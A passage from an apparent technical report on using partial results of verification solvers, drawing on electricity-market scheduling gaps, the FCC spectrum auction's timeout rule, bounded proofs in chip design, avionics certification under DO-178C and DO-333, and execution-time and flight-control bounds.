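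Solvers that compute no numerical bounds give a reviewer less to check. If a Marabou run stops early, its closed leaves can have valid Farkas vectors, but its open leaves may have nothing to check. The certificate would then cover only the inputs in the closed leaves.

The main practical obstacle is the size of the certificate. A tree with a million leaves and 300 eight-byte multipliers at each would take 2.4 gigabytes, before counting the proofs of the units' limits. Certificate size is already a research topic, as the title of *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) suggests. A weaker claim can have a smaller certificate, because the certificate can leave out everything below a node whose own bound is high enough to prove the claim. In the worked example, proving that the margin is positive takes both leaves, while proving that it is at least −0.15 takes only the three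 multipliers from before the split.

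## How operations research uses unfinished solves

Operations research applies mathematical models to practical decisions, such as which crew should fly which plane or which power stations should run tomorrow. Many of these decisions can be written as mixed-integer programs, which can also describe a ReLU network. The programs are often too large to solve completely, but practitioners rarely regard that as a failure. They stop the solver at a time limit or a target gap, use the best solution found so far (the incumbent), and report the gap between its value and the solver's bound on the optimum.

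### Stopping at a gap

Electricity markets work this way every day. In much of the United States, an independent system operator collects offers from power stations and decides which generating units will run each hour of the next day. Engineers call this the unit commitment problem. It needs integer variables because a unit is either on or off. Starting a unit also costs money, and many units can't run below a minimum output or restart soon after shutting down.

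The operator usually has only a few hours to produce a schedule. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, explain that its software stops once it has proved that a schedule is within a set tolerance of the optimum, or when it reaches a time limit. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024) mentions gaps of 0.1% and 0.001% as common in practice. CPLEX, a commercial solver, stops by default at a relative gap of 0.01%, according to Sioshansi and Tignor, in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*

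Let z be the cost of the chosen schedule, z* the unknown cost of the best one, and L the solver's dual bound. Then

z − z* ≤ z − L.

The left side is the money wasted and the right side is the reported gap. The waste may be much smaller than the gap, or zero, because a solver often finds the best schedule long before it can prove that no other schedule is cheaper. On a daily cost of $8 million, a gap of 0.1% means that more computation could save at most $8,000. The operator can weigh that sum against the cost of publishing the schedule late.

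PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, adopted mixed-integer programming without expecting to reach the exact optimum. *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment* (Eldridge and O'Neill, 2018) puts the resulting saving in production costs at $90 million a year.

### How benchmarks score a timeout

Researchers who compare solvers have to give each timeout a number, and the ranking can depend on which number they choose. Suppose two solvers attempt four problems with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. Solver A takes 10 seconds on each of the first three and times out on the fourth. Solver B takes 100 seconds on each of the first three and 500 on the fourth.

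| Measure | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted geometric mean | 37 s | 151 s |
| PAR10 | 1,508 s | 200 s |
| Share of problems on which it is fastest | 75% | 25% |
| Share solved within 10 times the fastest time | 75% | 100% |

The shifted geometric mean is a common choice for comparing optimisation solvers. For running times t₁ to tₙ and a shift s, here 10 seconds, it is

((t₁ + s) × … × (tₙ + s))^(1/n) − s.

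The shift keeps differences of a fraction of a second on easy problems from dominating the result. A timeout usually counts as the time limit, as if the solver had finished at that moment. Solver A's 37 seconds is therefore only a lower bound on its true mean, which would be higher if the fourth problem needed a week. If the limit were ten times longer and A still timed out, its score would rise only to 73 seconds, half of B's.

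PAR10 (penalised average runtime) is an average that counts each timeout as ten times the time limit. B scores far better than A on this measure. The factor of ten is a convention, so the score depends heavily on a judgement about how bad a timeout is. The score also doesn't show that A was ten times faster on most of the problems.

The last two rows of the table are points on a performance profile, a type of graph that Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced in 2002. For every factor τ, it plots the share of problems that a solver finishes within τ times the fastest solver's time. Timeouts keep the curve below 100%, so nobody has to invent running times for them. But the curves show only relative speed, and adding a third solver can change which of the first two looks better.

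The primal integral, which Timo Berthold proposed in 2013, measures how quickly a solver finds good solutions. It adds up, over the whole run, the incumbent's relative distance from the best known solution, counting the distance as 1 until there is an incumbent. If a solver finds its first solution after 10 seconds, 20% from the best, and a second after 60 seconds, 2% from the best, its score over 600 seconds is

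10 × 1 + 50 × 0.2 + 540 × 0.02 = 30.8.

A program with a low score is useful to anyone who needs a decent schedule soon. The score doesn't depend on the dual bound, so a program can score very well without ever proving anything.

None of these measures shows how close a timed-out run came to a proof. A run that stopped with a gap of 0.01% can get the same score as one that stopped with no dual bound, as in the verification contest.

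### Near-optimal electricity schedules

A small gap limits waste across the whole system, but the owner of a power station cares more about its own profit. *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) examined how much that profit can vary between schedules with nearly the same total cost.

The researchers used the offers of 276 generating units in New England on one winter day. The cheapest schedule cost $8,074,003. They produced other schedules with Lagrangian relaxation, the older method that most operators had relied on. It drops the requirement that supply match demand and instead puts a price on any mismatch, so the solver can schedule each unit separately. The solver adjusts these prices repeatedly, and a final step repairs any remaining mismatch. By varying how quickly the adjustments shrank, the researchers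 obtained eleven schedules that cost 0.53% to 1.82% more than the optimum.

In each of the eleven schedules, between 109 and 141 units had a different payoff than they would have had in the optimum. Payoff here means a unit's revenue minus the costs stated in its offer. The number of affected units did not follow the gap closely. It was 112 in the cheapest schedule, 128 in the most expensive, and 141 in one that was 1.21% above the optimum.

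Some payoffs changed because the schedule switched on different units. One unit that stays off in the optimum ran in several of the other schedules and lost up to $13,716 because it sold too little electricity to recover its start-up cost. Other payoffs changed because the price of electricity changed. In hour 19, all eleven schedules produced a price more than $45 per megawatt-hour above the price in the optimum. A unit that sold much of its output in that hour gained $479 on average, compared with a loss of $2,387 in the optimum, even though its own running schedule was usually the same.

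Operators commonly reimburse units whose revenue doesn't cover their offered costs. These make-whole payments reduced the average change in payoff to less than $0.40 per megawatt-hour, from a range of $5.57 to $73.66. They did not reduce unexpected gains, and in every schedule at least one unit's payoff still differed by more than $23,000.

Branch and bound came much closer to the optimum on the same problem. CPLEX found five schedules before the best one, and the first was already within 0.005% of it. Yet the price for hour 11 was $114.95 under that first schedule, almost double the $59.72 under the best one. Two units with identical offers had identical schedules in the optimum but different ones in all five earlier solutions. With make-whole payments, the differences in payoff almost disappeared.

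They reappeared when Sioshansi and colleagues solved the operator's full problem, which also includes bids from buyers, several types of reserve capacity and limits on the transmission network. The aim is then to maximise the total benefit from trade, which was $10.9 million at the optimum. CPLEX went through 38 schedules before finding it. The table lists six of them, with make-whole payments included:

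| Schedule | Shortfall from optimum | Relative shortfall | Average change in payoff per MWh | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130,141 | 1.2% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 17 | $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20 | $6,768 | 0.062% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 30 | $306 | 0.0028% | $0.01 | $0.79 |
| 34 | $111 | 0.0010% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38 | $0.09 | below 0.000001% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

The total benefit improves at every step, but the payoffs don't steadily approach their optimal values. Schedule 34 is over a hundred times closer to the optimum than schedule 17, but its average change in payoff is more than six times as large. Prices are just as erratic. Schedule 37 falls only $11 short of the optimum, but one of its hourly prices is 3% too low.

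Such differences can persist over a full year. Sioshansi and Tignor simulated New England's market for the whole of 2005 with stopping gaps of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero, and found substantial differences in annual payoffs, particularly for peaking plants, which run mainly when demand is high. Eldridge and O'Neill suggest that because the solver is deterministic, it may keep returning similar solutions on days with similar conditions, to the benefit of the same owners. They also note that this could give owners an opportunity to game the market.

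Solving to the exact optimum wouldn't always help, because a problem can have more than one optimal solution. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) cites evidence that this is true of many integer programs, including those that match kidney donors with patients. The optimal solutions all have a gap of zero, but they may select different patients for transplants.

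### A bound that does cover payments

Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs traced much of the instability in electricity markets to the way operators set prices. Their example has 15 generators, five of each type, and demand just above 225 megawatt-hours:

| Type | Possible output of each | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 25 MWh | $15 |
| 2 | anything from 0 to 25 MWh | $10 |
| 3 | anything from 0 to 25 MWh | $25 |

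The cheapest schedule runs all five type 2 generators and four of the five type 1 generators, and takes the tiny remainder from type 3. Any one of the type 1 generators can be left out, so five schedules are equally good.

Standard pricing fixes the on/off decisions and then charges the cost of supplying a little more electricity. Here that comes from type 3, so the price is $25. Each type 1 generator that runs earns

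25 × ($25 − $15) = $250,

while the one left out earns nothing. If the solver happens to choose a different optimal schedule, $250 moves from one owner to another at no change in total cost.

The alternative is to calculate prices from a relaxation in which generators can be partly on. A little more electricity would then come from the idle type 1 generator, which sets the price at $15. Type 1 generators break even whether or not they run, so their owners have no reason to care which schedule the solver picks.

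Prices from such a relaxation don't depend on the chosen schedule, and this allowed Eldridge and colleagues to prove a general limit. Let R be the lowest cost in the relaxed problem. Adding up the changes in every generator's profit and in what consumers pay, compared with the optimal schedule, gives

total change ≤ 2(z − L) + 4(z − R).

The first term shrinks as the solver closes its gap, and the second is small if the relaxation is tight. Standard pricing has no comparable guarantee. On a test system with 96 generators, payments shifted by an average of 10.1% of system cost under standard prices, 2.28% with a loose relaxation and 0.12% with a tight one. On larger cases with about 1,000 generators, the average fell from 0.80% with standard prices to 0.01% with the tight relaxation.

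A bound on one quantity does not limit another unless someone proves a connection between them. The solver's gap always limited total cost, but it limited individual payments only after a change in the pricing rule and a separate theorem.

Network verification has the same problem. A dual bound of −0.15 on the aircraft property limits how far the "clear of conflict" score can exceed its threshold. It doesn't limit how often that happens or how sharp a turn the network then commands. An engineer who needs either figure has to bound it directly or prove a relation that derives it from the margin. The 2η allowance for the deployed code is an example of such a relation.

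### The spectrum auction and its rule for timeouts

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held an auction to move radio spectrum from television to mobile internet. The FCC paid some television stations to give up their broadcasting rights, moved the remaining stations into fewer channels, and sold the freed spectrum to mobile carriers. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2018) reports that the sale raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters.

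The price offered to each station started high and fell step by step. A station could accept each new offer or leave the auction and stay on air, in which case the FCC guaranteed it a channel. Before lowering an offer, the software therefore had to check that the station would still fit:

1. It took the station together with all those that had already left the auction.
2. It searched for a way to give each of them a channel without harmful interference.
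3. If it found one, it lowered the offer and the station could respond.
4. If it did not, it froze the price. The station could no longer leave, and unless a later stage of the auction made more channels available, it would receive that amount for its rights.

The search in step 2 is NP-complete, and a single auction could need tens of thousands of these checks, one after another. In *Solving the Station Repacking Problem*, Fréchette, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2016) limited each check to 60 seconds and tested solvers on 10,000 problems from the FCC's simulations. They had already removed the easy cases, in which the new station fits without moving any others.

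CPLEX and Gurobi each solved fewer than half of the problems in time, and the best off-the-shelf solver for logical formulas solved fewer than three quarters. The researchers then built a specialised solver, SATFC. Each new problem adds one station to a set that already fits, so SATFC first tries to rearrange only that station and its neighbours. It also stores earlier answers, each of which can settle a huge number of later problems. If a set of stations fits, so does every smaller set within it, and if a set doesn't fit, neither does any set that contains it.

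SATFC solved 99.0% of the problems within 0.2 seconds and 99.6% within a minute. Some of the test problems probably came from the same simulated auctions as the stored answers, which would make those answers look more useful than they are. Without the stored answers, SATFC still solved 98%.

A few timeouts were inevitable, and the auction treated each one as proof that the station didn't fit. Fréchette and colleagues justify this rule by comparing the two possible errors. Wrongly concluding that a station fits could wreck the auction, because the FCC might have promised channels to more stations than it could accommodate. The opposite error keeps the station's price too high, which costs the government money but leaves the outcome workable.

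The rule is a poor guide to what is likely to be true. Using every solver available, the researchers settled 9,963 of the 10,000 problems, and the stations fitted in 9,871 of those, about 99%, so the stations in a new problem would probably fit too. The stations may be less likely to fit in the 37 unsettled problems, since no solver could settle them, but nothing suggests that all 37 were impossible. The FCC could adopt "doesn't fit" as its default without believing it, because it could accept the consequences of being wrong.

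### What the timeouts cost

The actual auction used a later version of SATFC, which Newman and colleagues tested on a new set of 10,000 difficult problems. Within a minute, it found a valid assignment for 9,482, proved 121 impossible and left 397 undecided, a success rate of 96.03%. In national simulations that also counted the easy cases, its success rate was 99.902%. A reader who saw only the second figure could easily underestimate how often the solver failed on difficult problems.

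Newman and colleagues also simulated 20 national auctions with weaker solvers, again treating a timeout as if the station did not fit. The greedy checker in the table tests only whether the new station fits without moving any others. PicoSAT is an off-the-shelf solver for logical formulas.

| Solver | Checks left unsolved | Average cost compared with SATFC |
|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 0.098% | – |
| PicoSAT | 0.235% | 1.5 times ($0.99 billion more) |
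| Gurobi | 0.257% | 2.2 times ($2.39 billion more) |
| Greedy checker | 1.969% | 3.6 times ($5.11 billion more) |

PicoSAT and Gurobi left nearly the same share of checks unsolved, differing by about 0.02 percentage points, but their costs differed by $1.4 billion. A timeout is most expensive when it freezes a station whose price is still high, and a count of timeouts doesn't show when they happened. The solvers also faced different sequences of problems, because each frozen station changed the rest of the auction.

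Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues later ran more detailed simulations, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, using two models of the stations' value to their owners. Replacing SATFC with the best off-the-shelf solver raised the average cost by 22% to 45%. The solvers ranked in the same order by cost as they did on the benchmark of difficult problems. The share of problems solved was therefore a good guide to which solver to choose, but not to how much money the choice would save.

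### Good decisions and worst cases

Grid operators and the FCC could act on unfinished searches because they had a usable solution when time ran out. An operator's incumbent is a complete schedule that meets demand. If the dual bound were wrong, the operator would misjudge how much money it was wasting, but the schedule would still work.

In verification, an incumbent that doesn't violate the property is almost useless to the safety engineer. The dual bound alone has to support the claim, so if the bound is wrong, the claim may be false.

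| | Electricity schedule | Spectrum check | Robustness query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search looks for | a cheap schedule | a channel for every station | an input that breaks the property |
| If it succeeds | the operator uses the schedule | the price can fall | the claim is false |
| If time runs out | the operator uses the best schedule so far | the price stays high | the claim remains unproved |

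The spectrum check looks most like verification, since both have a yes-or-no answer, but finding a solution has opposite consequences. A valid channel assignment, which anyone can check in moments, allows the auction to proceed, whereas a counterexample blocks the safety claim. The best off-the-shelf solver in Fréchette and colleagues' tests could find valid assignments but could never prove that none existed. This hardly mattered, because a valid assignment nearly always existed. Adversarial attacks can likewise find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist, which is a serious limitation in verification because the safety claim depends on that proof.

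The auction's rule for timeouts carries over more easily, since a safety case can also count an unresolved check as failed. The consequences are harder to predict, though. The FCC knew that a timeout would at worst leave it paying a price it had already offered. A safety engineer who follows the rule may have to send a few more situations to a fallback system, or may have to not deploy the network at all.

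Stopping with a gap remaining is most useful when developers choose between networks. Tjeng and colleagues lowered the proved limit on SDP_d-MLP_A's error rate by pruning it, without knowing whether a different amount of pruning would have lowered the limit further. The pruned network is a usable incumbent, like a grid operator's schedule. Developers can stop searching for a better network at any time, provided that the bound on the chosen one is valid.

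## How engineering certification treats inconclusive analysis

Unlike grid operators, engineers who approve a chip for manufacture or software for an aircraft need to know that a particular failure can never happen. Their analysis tools also run out of time before reaching an answer. Several fields have developed ways to use the partial results, and chip design has the most explicit procedure.

### Bounded proofs in chip design

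A digital chip stores its state in flip-flops, small circuits that hold one bit each, and updates that state at each tick of its clock. Engineers usually prove properties of a chip with a model checker, which starts from the state after a reset and covers every state the design could reach after one cycle, two cycles and so on, for all possible inputs. They write the properties as assertions, such as a rule that data leaving the chip must match the data that entered it.

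If the tool runs out of time after checking N cycles without finding a violation, it has still proved that no sequence of inputs can break the assertion within N cycles of a reset. Engineers call this a bounded proof, and N is its proof depth. It is an anytime bound, but unlike a dual bound on a margin, it limits how soon a failure could occur rather than how severe it could be.

A bounded proof can amount to a full one. Singhal (2025), in *Formal Verification (FV) in Chip Design*, gives an example of a design with three flip-flops, which allow eight states. From the reset state, the design can reach two new states in the first cycle and two more in the second. The third cycle adds none, so these five states, including reset, are all it can ever reach. The assertion forbids a state outside the five, so the three-cycle search proves that the assertion always holds.

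Few real designs allow this. Thirty flip-flops give about a billion possible states, and some structures take many cycles to fill. An 8-bit counter, for example, needs 255 cycles to reach its maximum. Running time also tends to grow exponentially with depth. In *Sign-off with Bounded Formal Verification Proofs*, Kim, Park and colleagues report that one design with more than 30,000 flip-flops took 253 seconds to analyze to a depth of 10 cycles and 9,112 seconds to a depth of 13. They could not reach 14 within eight hours.

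Kim and colleagues, who worked at Samsung and the verification company Oski Technology, observe that users traditionally ignored bounded proofs, and that commercial tools encouraged this by labelling them "inconclusive" or "explored". They propose working out a required proof depth, a number of cycles within which all the relevant behaviour of the design appears. A bounded proof that reaches this depth is as useful as a full one.

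They developed the method for sign-off, when a team commits to a design as ready for the next stage. Mistakes then are expensive because the cost of fixing a bug rises steeply as a chip approaches manufacture. Singhal recalls that a division error in Intel's Pentium processor led to a $475 million charge in the 1990s.

### Finding the required depth

The method has six steps, many of which Kim and colleagues describe as subjective:

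1. Measure the latency. Engineers ask the tool for the shortest run in which valid output appears, and allow extra cycles for start-up and long inputs.
2. Study the design's structures. Queues, counters and memories each need a certain number of cycles to fill up or pass through all their states.
3. List the corner cases. An example is a queue that fills up because the output has stalled. The tool finds the shortest run that leads to each case.
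4. Measure coverage. The tool reports which parts of the design's code it can exercise within the proved depth, and engineers investigate the rest.
5. Look at earlier failures. If counterexamples cluster around certain depths and then stop, a depth a few cycles further on is usually enough.
6. Set up safety nets. Engineers keep looking for bugs by other means, because a bug beyond the chosen depth would show that their estimate was too low.

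Kim and colleagues applied the method to two designs. One was the crossbar that connects the eight cores of the OpenSPARC T1 processor to its shared cache, where the assertion was that outgoing data match incoming data. The other was a commercial on-chip network that must never deadlock. The table gives the depth, in cycles, that each step suggested:

| Step | Crossbar | On-chip network |
|---|---|---|
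| Latency | 5 | 3 |
| Structures | 21 | 13 |
| Corner cases | 23 | 29 |
| Full code coverage | 21 | 20 |
| Last counterexample | – | 19 |

The crossbar can hold 18 requests for each destination. The first takes 4 cycles to get through and the other 17 take at least one each, which gives 21. Stalls and two-part requests raised the figure to 23, and the engineers added one more cycle for safety, so the required depth was 24.

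For the on-chip network, the bounded proof reached 31 cycles in 12 hours. The deepest corner case the engineers had listed could not occur before cycle 29, so a team that looked only at coverage and earlier failures might have stopped too early, at 20. Full coverage means that the tool has exercised every part of the code, but some failures occur only with a particular combination of parts.

The crossbar was harder to analyse. The engineers estimated from the trend in running times that the tool would need 991 days to reach 24 cycles, so they changed the model. They narrowed the data buses, which made each cycle faster to analyse. They also let the two counters that manage each queue start at any shared value instead of zero. The tool could then reach the last storage slot almost immediately, and the required depth fell to 9 cycles, which the tool reached in 149 seconds.

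### The PCI Express tag example

Kim and colleagues explain this kind of change, called an abstraction, with a design for PCI Express, a standard connection between a processor and devices such as graphics cards. The transmitting side gives each request a unique tag. A tag allocator hands out the tags and takes each one back when its request is complete. If no tags are free, it signals "empty" and new requests have to wait, which engineers call back-pressure.

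Because the allocator starts with a large supply of free tags, the interesting cases of back-pressure appear only after 1,024 cycles. No formal tool could search that deep. The engineers therefore replaced the allocator with a model that follows a single tag, chosen arbitrarily. The model either has the tag or has given it out, and it obeys three rules:

- One cycle after a request, it either grants a tag or signals "empty".
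- While it has the tag, it cannot signal "empty".
- While the tag is out, it cannot grant that tag again.

The rules don't constrain anything else. Once the tag is allocated, the model may signal "empty" even if the real allocator would still have hundreds of tags left, so the tool can examine back-pressure after a few cycles.

Like the triangle relaxation of a ReLU, the model allows everything the real allocator can do, and more. A proof that uses the model is therefore valid for the real design, provided the real allocator obeys the three rules. A failure found with the model may not occur in the real design, so an engineer has to examine it. The engineers can prove that the allocator obeys the rules by analysing it alone, assuming that the rest of the design returns tags correctly. They must then check that assumption on the rest of the design.

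### When the estimate is too low

Engineers must judge how deep a proof needs to go, even though the depth it reaches is a mathematical result. Kim and colleagues describe a design in which one component can send requests only every fourth cycle. If the other components trigger failures at cycle N, this one might trigger its first at N + 8, so a proof to N + 7 would seem deep enough but miss that failure. In one of their projects, a simulation revealed a condition they had overlooked, and they had to redo the depth analysis.

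*The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification*, by Parmar, Singleton and Jacob, describes a worse case. A team used 141 assertions to check a branch prediction unit, the part of a processor that guesses which instructions will come next. More than 80% of the assertions had only bounded proofs. After reviewing the design with its developers, the team decided that a bound of 15 cycles was enough and declared the verification complete.

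Parmar and colleagues then had a tool generate situations throughout the design and find the shortest run that reached each one, which showed that 15 cycles were too few. When they searched further, 33 of the 141 assertions failed at depths between 16 and 20 cycles. The failures exposed four bugs, all of which caused wrong predictions.

The bounded proofs were correct, since the assertions did hold for 15 cycles. The mistake was in arguing that 15 cycles were enough. Parmar and colleagues work for Synopsys, which sells tools for this kind of analysis. Their one case shows that experienced engineers can accept a depth just short of where the failures begin, but not how often such mistakes happen.

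They also inserted 2,150 artificial faults into the design, a technique known as mutation coverage, and the assertions missed about 30% of them. No proof depth could have fixed this weakness, but eight new assertions closed the gaps. Singhal's 2025 version of the six steps includes mutation coverage among the safety nets.

In *"Bounded Proof" sign-off with formal coverage*, Anand, Chen and colleagues give coverage a larger role. Their team at Intel had relied on manual analysis of proof depths, which they found laborious, error-prone and impossible to cross-check. In their new procedure, engineers still calculate the required depth by hand, but a coverage report must then support it.

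They tested the procedure on two designs that process network packets. The first needed a proof to 22 cycles, and the tool reached 28. But coverage was only 99%, and when the engineers looked into the missing 1%, they found a mistake in their setup. They had allowed a queue to start at any position, but an internal reset moved it back to zero in the second cycle. The proof had therefore covered fewer situations than they thought. After they corrected the mistake, coverage rose to 100%.

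The second design needed a proof covering 64 cycles, and the tool's proof covered 80. Four items in the code could be reached only after more than 80 cycles. The engineers examined these and waived them because they belonged to logic that the assertion was not meant to check. The tool could neither reach another 22 items nor prove them unreachable, and the paper gives no reason for accepting those. They made up only 0.6% of the active items, but a reviewer would still need a reason to accept them, since they could have been reachable after cycle 80.

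### What DO-178C and DO-333 require

Software for civil aircraft follows the DO-178C standard, which sets objectives for developers, with stricter demands for more critical software. Developers normally meet these objectives through reviews, analysis and tests. DO-333, a supplement issued with the standard in 2011, allows formal proofs to replace some of this work. Moy and Ledinot (2013) write in *Testing or Formal Verification* that developers may use formal methods as their main evidence for many objectives or only for a few.

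Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, describe the supplement as it stood in 2010, while their committee was still drafting it. A developer who wants credit for a formal analysis has to meet three conditions:

- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method is sound.
- The developer describes and justifies every assumption behind the analysis.

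The second condition rules out sampling tools like SobolBox, but not incomplete verifiers. The third condition matters most for bounded proofs. A developer who uses a bounded proof as evidence that a failure never occurs has to assume that nothing new happens after cycle N, and to justify that assumption with the analysis behind the required depth.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a model checker may be unable to decide a property if the model is too complex. The developer then has to meet the objective in another way. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the primary means of verifying the executable program. The guidance therefore allows partial use of formal methods, but it gives credit by objective or requirement. A proof that a margin never falls below −0.15 would count towards a requirement that the margin stay at or above −0.15, but could not by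 itself satisfy a requirement that it be positive.

Falling back on testing is less convincing for neural networks. If developers relied on testing for the four collision-avoidance networks whose verification timed out in 2017, they would be using the method whose limits had motivated the proofs.

When another proof method is available, it is a better fallback. Dassault Aviation checked a few hundred assertions about the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them, and automated theorem provers handled the rest after an expert added a few assertions about functions with heavy numerical calculation. Setting up the analysis took about a month of one person's work, and it saved about as much work on each later software release.

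DO-333 also replaces a measure called structural coverage, which shows how much of the code a set of tests has executed. A proof doesn't execute the code, so the supplement requires four other checks. The developer must show that:

- the verification evidence covers each requirement completely, including the assumptions behind it;
- the requirements specify what the software should do under all input conditions;
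- outputs do not depend on inputs in unintended ways;
- the program contains no code that serves no requirement.

The second check addresses a gap that a more powerful solver cannot close, because a solver proves only the properties someone has written down. The fourth check is hard to apply to a neural network, whose individual weights don't correspond to particular requirements.

If the developer proves a property of the source code, they must also show that the property still holds in the compiled program that the aircraft runs. Airbus met this requirement by analysing the compiler's output. Its proofs replaced some software testing for the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. *DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, gives worked examples of theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation applied to a flight guidance system.

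### Qualifying the tool

A developer who relies on a tool's answers also has to show that the tool is dependable. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to do this, which the industry calls tool qualification. The effort depends on how critical the software is and on what could happen if the tool made a mistake. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* gives the levels, with 1 the strictest and software level A the most critical:

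| Use of the tool | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps to produce the software and could introduce an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It automates a check, and the developer uses the result to drop or reduce other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It automates a check and could miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same verifier can therefore need different levels of qualification in different projects. If a developer uses it only to automate one check, qualification level 5 is enough. If the developer also uses the proof to justify skipping a different check, a false proof could do more damage, so the verifier needs qualification level 4 for software at levels A and B.

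Few formal verification tools had been qualified, so NASA commissioned a study of whether qualifying them was feasible. Between 2014 and 2016, the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2. Instead of qualifying the verification tool itself, a developer can qualify only a program that checks the tool's certificates. This takes much less human effort, but the developer must produce and check a certificate for every claim. This approach would suit network verifiers, which are complicated and change every year, as long as the certificates remain small enough to check.

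### Guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace studied whether formal methods could support the approval of neural networks. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the project, which ended in 2023. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so an error would be less urgent than one in flight.

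The project showed that formal methods can provide evidence about a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It also concluded that the tools needed further development to scale and to apply more widely, particularly to models with many inputs. The summary has no rule for queries that a verifier leaves unresolved. Collins has since proved error limits for an avionics function, one region at a time, but that method also works only for functions with few inputs.

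EASA's concept papers on AI describe objectives for machine learning, and ForMuLA examined how formal methods could meet some of them. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a follow-up research project, notes several areas in the concept papers where developers still need efficient and practical ways to show compliance.

EASA is also developing formal rules. In response to the European Union's AI Act, it has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation.

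Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. Its main standard, ED-324 or ARP6983, covers the development and approval of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until it is final, a developer with a partial bound on a network can argue from the general principles of DO-333 but has no finished industry standard for machine learning.

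### Execution time

Engineers who analyze software timing already use lower and upper bounds directly. Each task in flight software has to finish before a deadline, so they need to know its worst-case execution time. Running the program gives a lower bound on this time, because some untested input might take longer. Static analysis gives an upper bound by reasoning about every path through the program.

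A common way to calculate the upper bound is to write the problem as an integer program. The tool limits the time that each block of code can take and the number of times each loop can repeat. It then looks for the combination of blocks with the greatest total time:

maximise Σ cᵢ·nᵢ,

where cᵢ is the longest time for block i and nᵢ is the number of times it runs. Constraints on the nᵢ describe how the program can move from one block to another.

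Suppose that a task spends 20 microseconds on setup and then repeats a loop ten times. Each repetition takes either 30 or 80 microseconds. If the tool knows nothing else, it has to assume the slow route every time, which gives

20 + 10 × 80 = 820.

If it can also prove that the slow route occurs at most four times, the bound falls to

20 + 4 × 80 + 6 × 30 = 520.

If the longest run in tests took 440 microseconds, the true worst case is between 440 and 520. A deadline of 600 is safe, one of 400 is not, and one of 500 is undecided. With a deadline of 900, the developer could have stopped at the first bound.

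Finding the limits for the individual blocks is the hard part, because how long an instruction takes depends on what the processor has stored in its cache and which other instructions are in progress. Sound tools therefore analyse sets of possible processor states and keep every state that might occur. They cannot just assume that each instruction takes its own longest time, because on some processors a fast memory access can make the whole program slower by changing the order of later steps.

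Brown and colleagues list worst-case execution time among the properties for which formal analysis can replace tests. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus calculates it directly from the executable program. AbsInt, which sells tools for this analysis, notes in *Relation to safety standards* that DO-333 names execution-time bounds as a standard application of abstract interpretation.

A claim based on this kind of analysis relies on the upper bound. Measurements can check the bound, since a single run that exceeds it would prove it wrong. DO-178C asks developers to address worst-case timing but doesn't insist on a proved bound. On processors with several cores, programs can delay one another by competing for memory, and a sound bound may be too loose to use. Developers then often take the longest time they have measured and add a safety margin. That figure depends on a judgement about how much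 worse the untested cases could be, so it isn't a proved upper bound.

### Flight-control clearance

Before an aircraft flies, its developers must show that the control system keeps it stable even if its weight, balance and aerodynamics differ from the values in their model. This is called clearance. One tool for it is the structured singular value, written μ, which the control theorist John Doyle introduced in 1982. It measures how close the allowed uncertainties can bring the system to instability.

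To calculate μ, engineers scale each uncertain quantity so that its allowed range runs from −1 to 1, and put these quantities on the diagonal of a matrix Δ. A second matrix, M, describes how the rest of the system links them at a given frequency. If the system is stable with no uncertainty, it reaches the edge of instability when

det(I − MΔ) = 0.

The size of Δ is its largest entry, ignoring signs, and μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ that satisfies this equation. If μ is below 1 at every frequency, no allowed combination of uncertainties can make the system unstable. Calculating μ exactly is NP-hard in general, so software normally computes a lower and an upper bound.

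Consider two uncertain quantities, δ₁ and δ₂, and a matrix M with zeros on the diagonal and 1.6 and 0.4 in the other two places. The equation becomes

1 − 0.64·δ₁·δ₂ = 0.

Any solution gives a lower bound on μ. A search might find δ₁ = 1.5 and δ₂ = 1.04. Since the larger value is 1.5, μ is at least 1/1.5, or 0.67. For the upper bound, the software may choose any positive scaling factor d, and μ can never exceed

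max(1.6·d, 0.4/d).

With d = 1, the upper bound is 1.6, which doesn't settle whether the system is stable. With d = 0.6, the bound is 0.96, which proves the system is stable. The best choice, d = 0.5, gives 0.8, the exact value of μ, but the engineer doesn't need the exact value just to show stability. As with the slopes α in bound propagation, every choice of d gives a valid bound, so the software can stop at any time.

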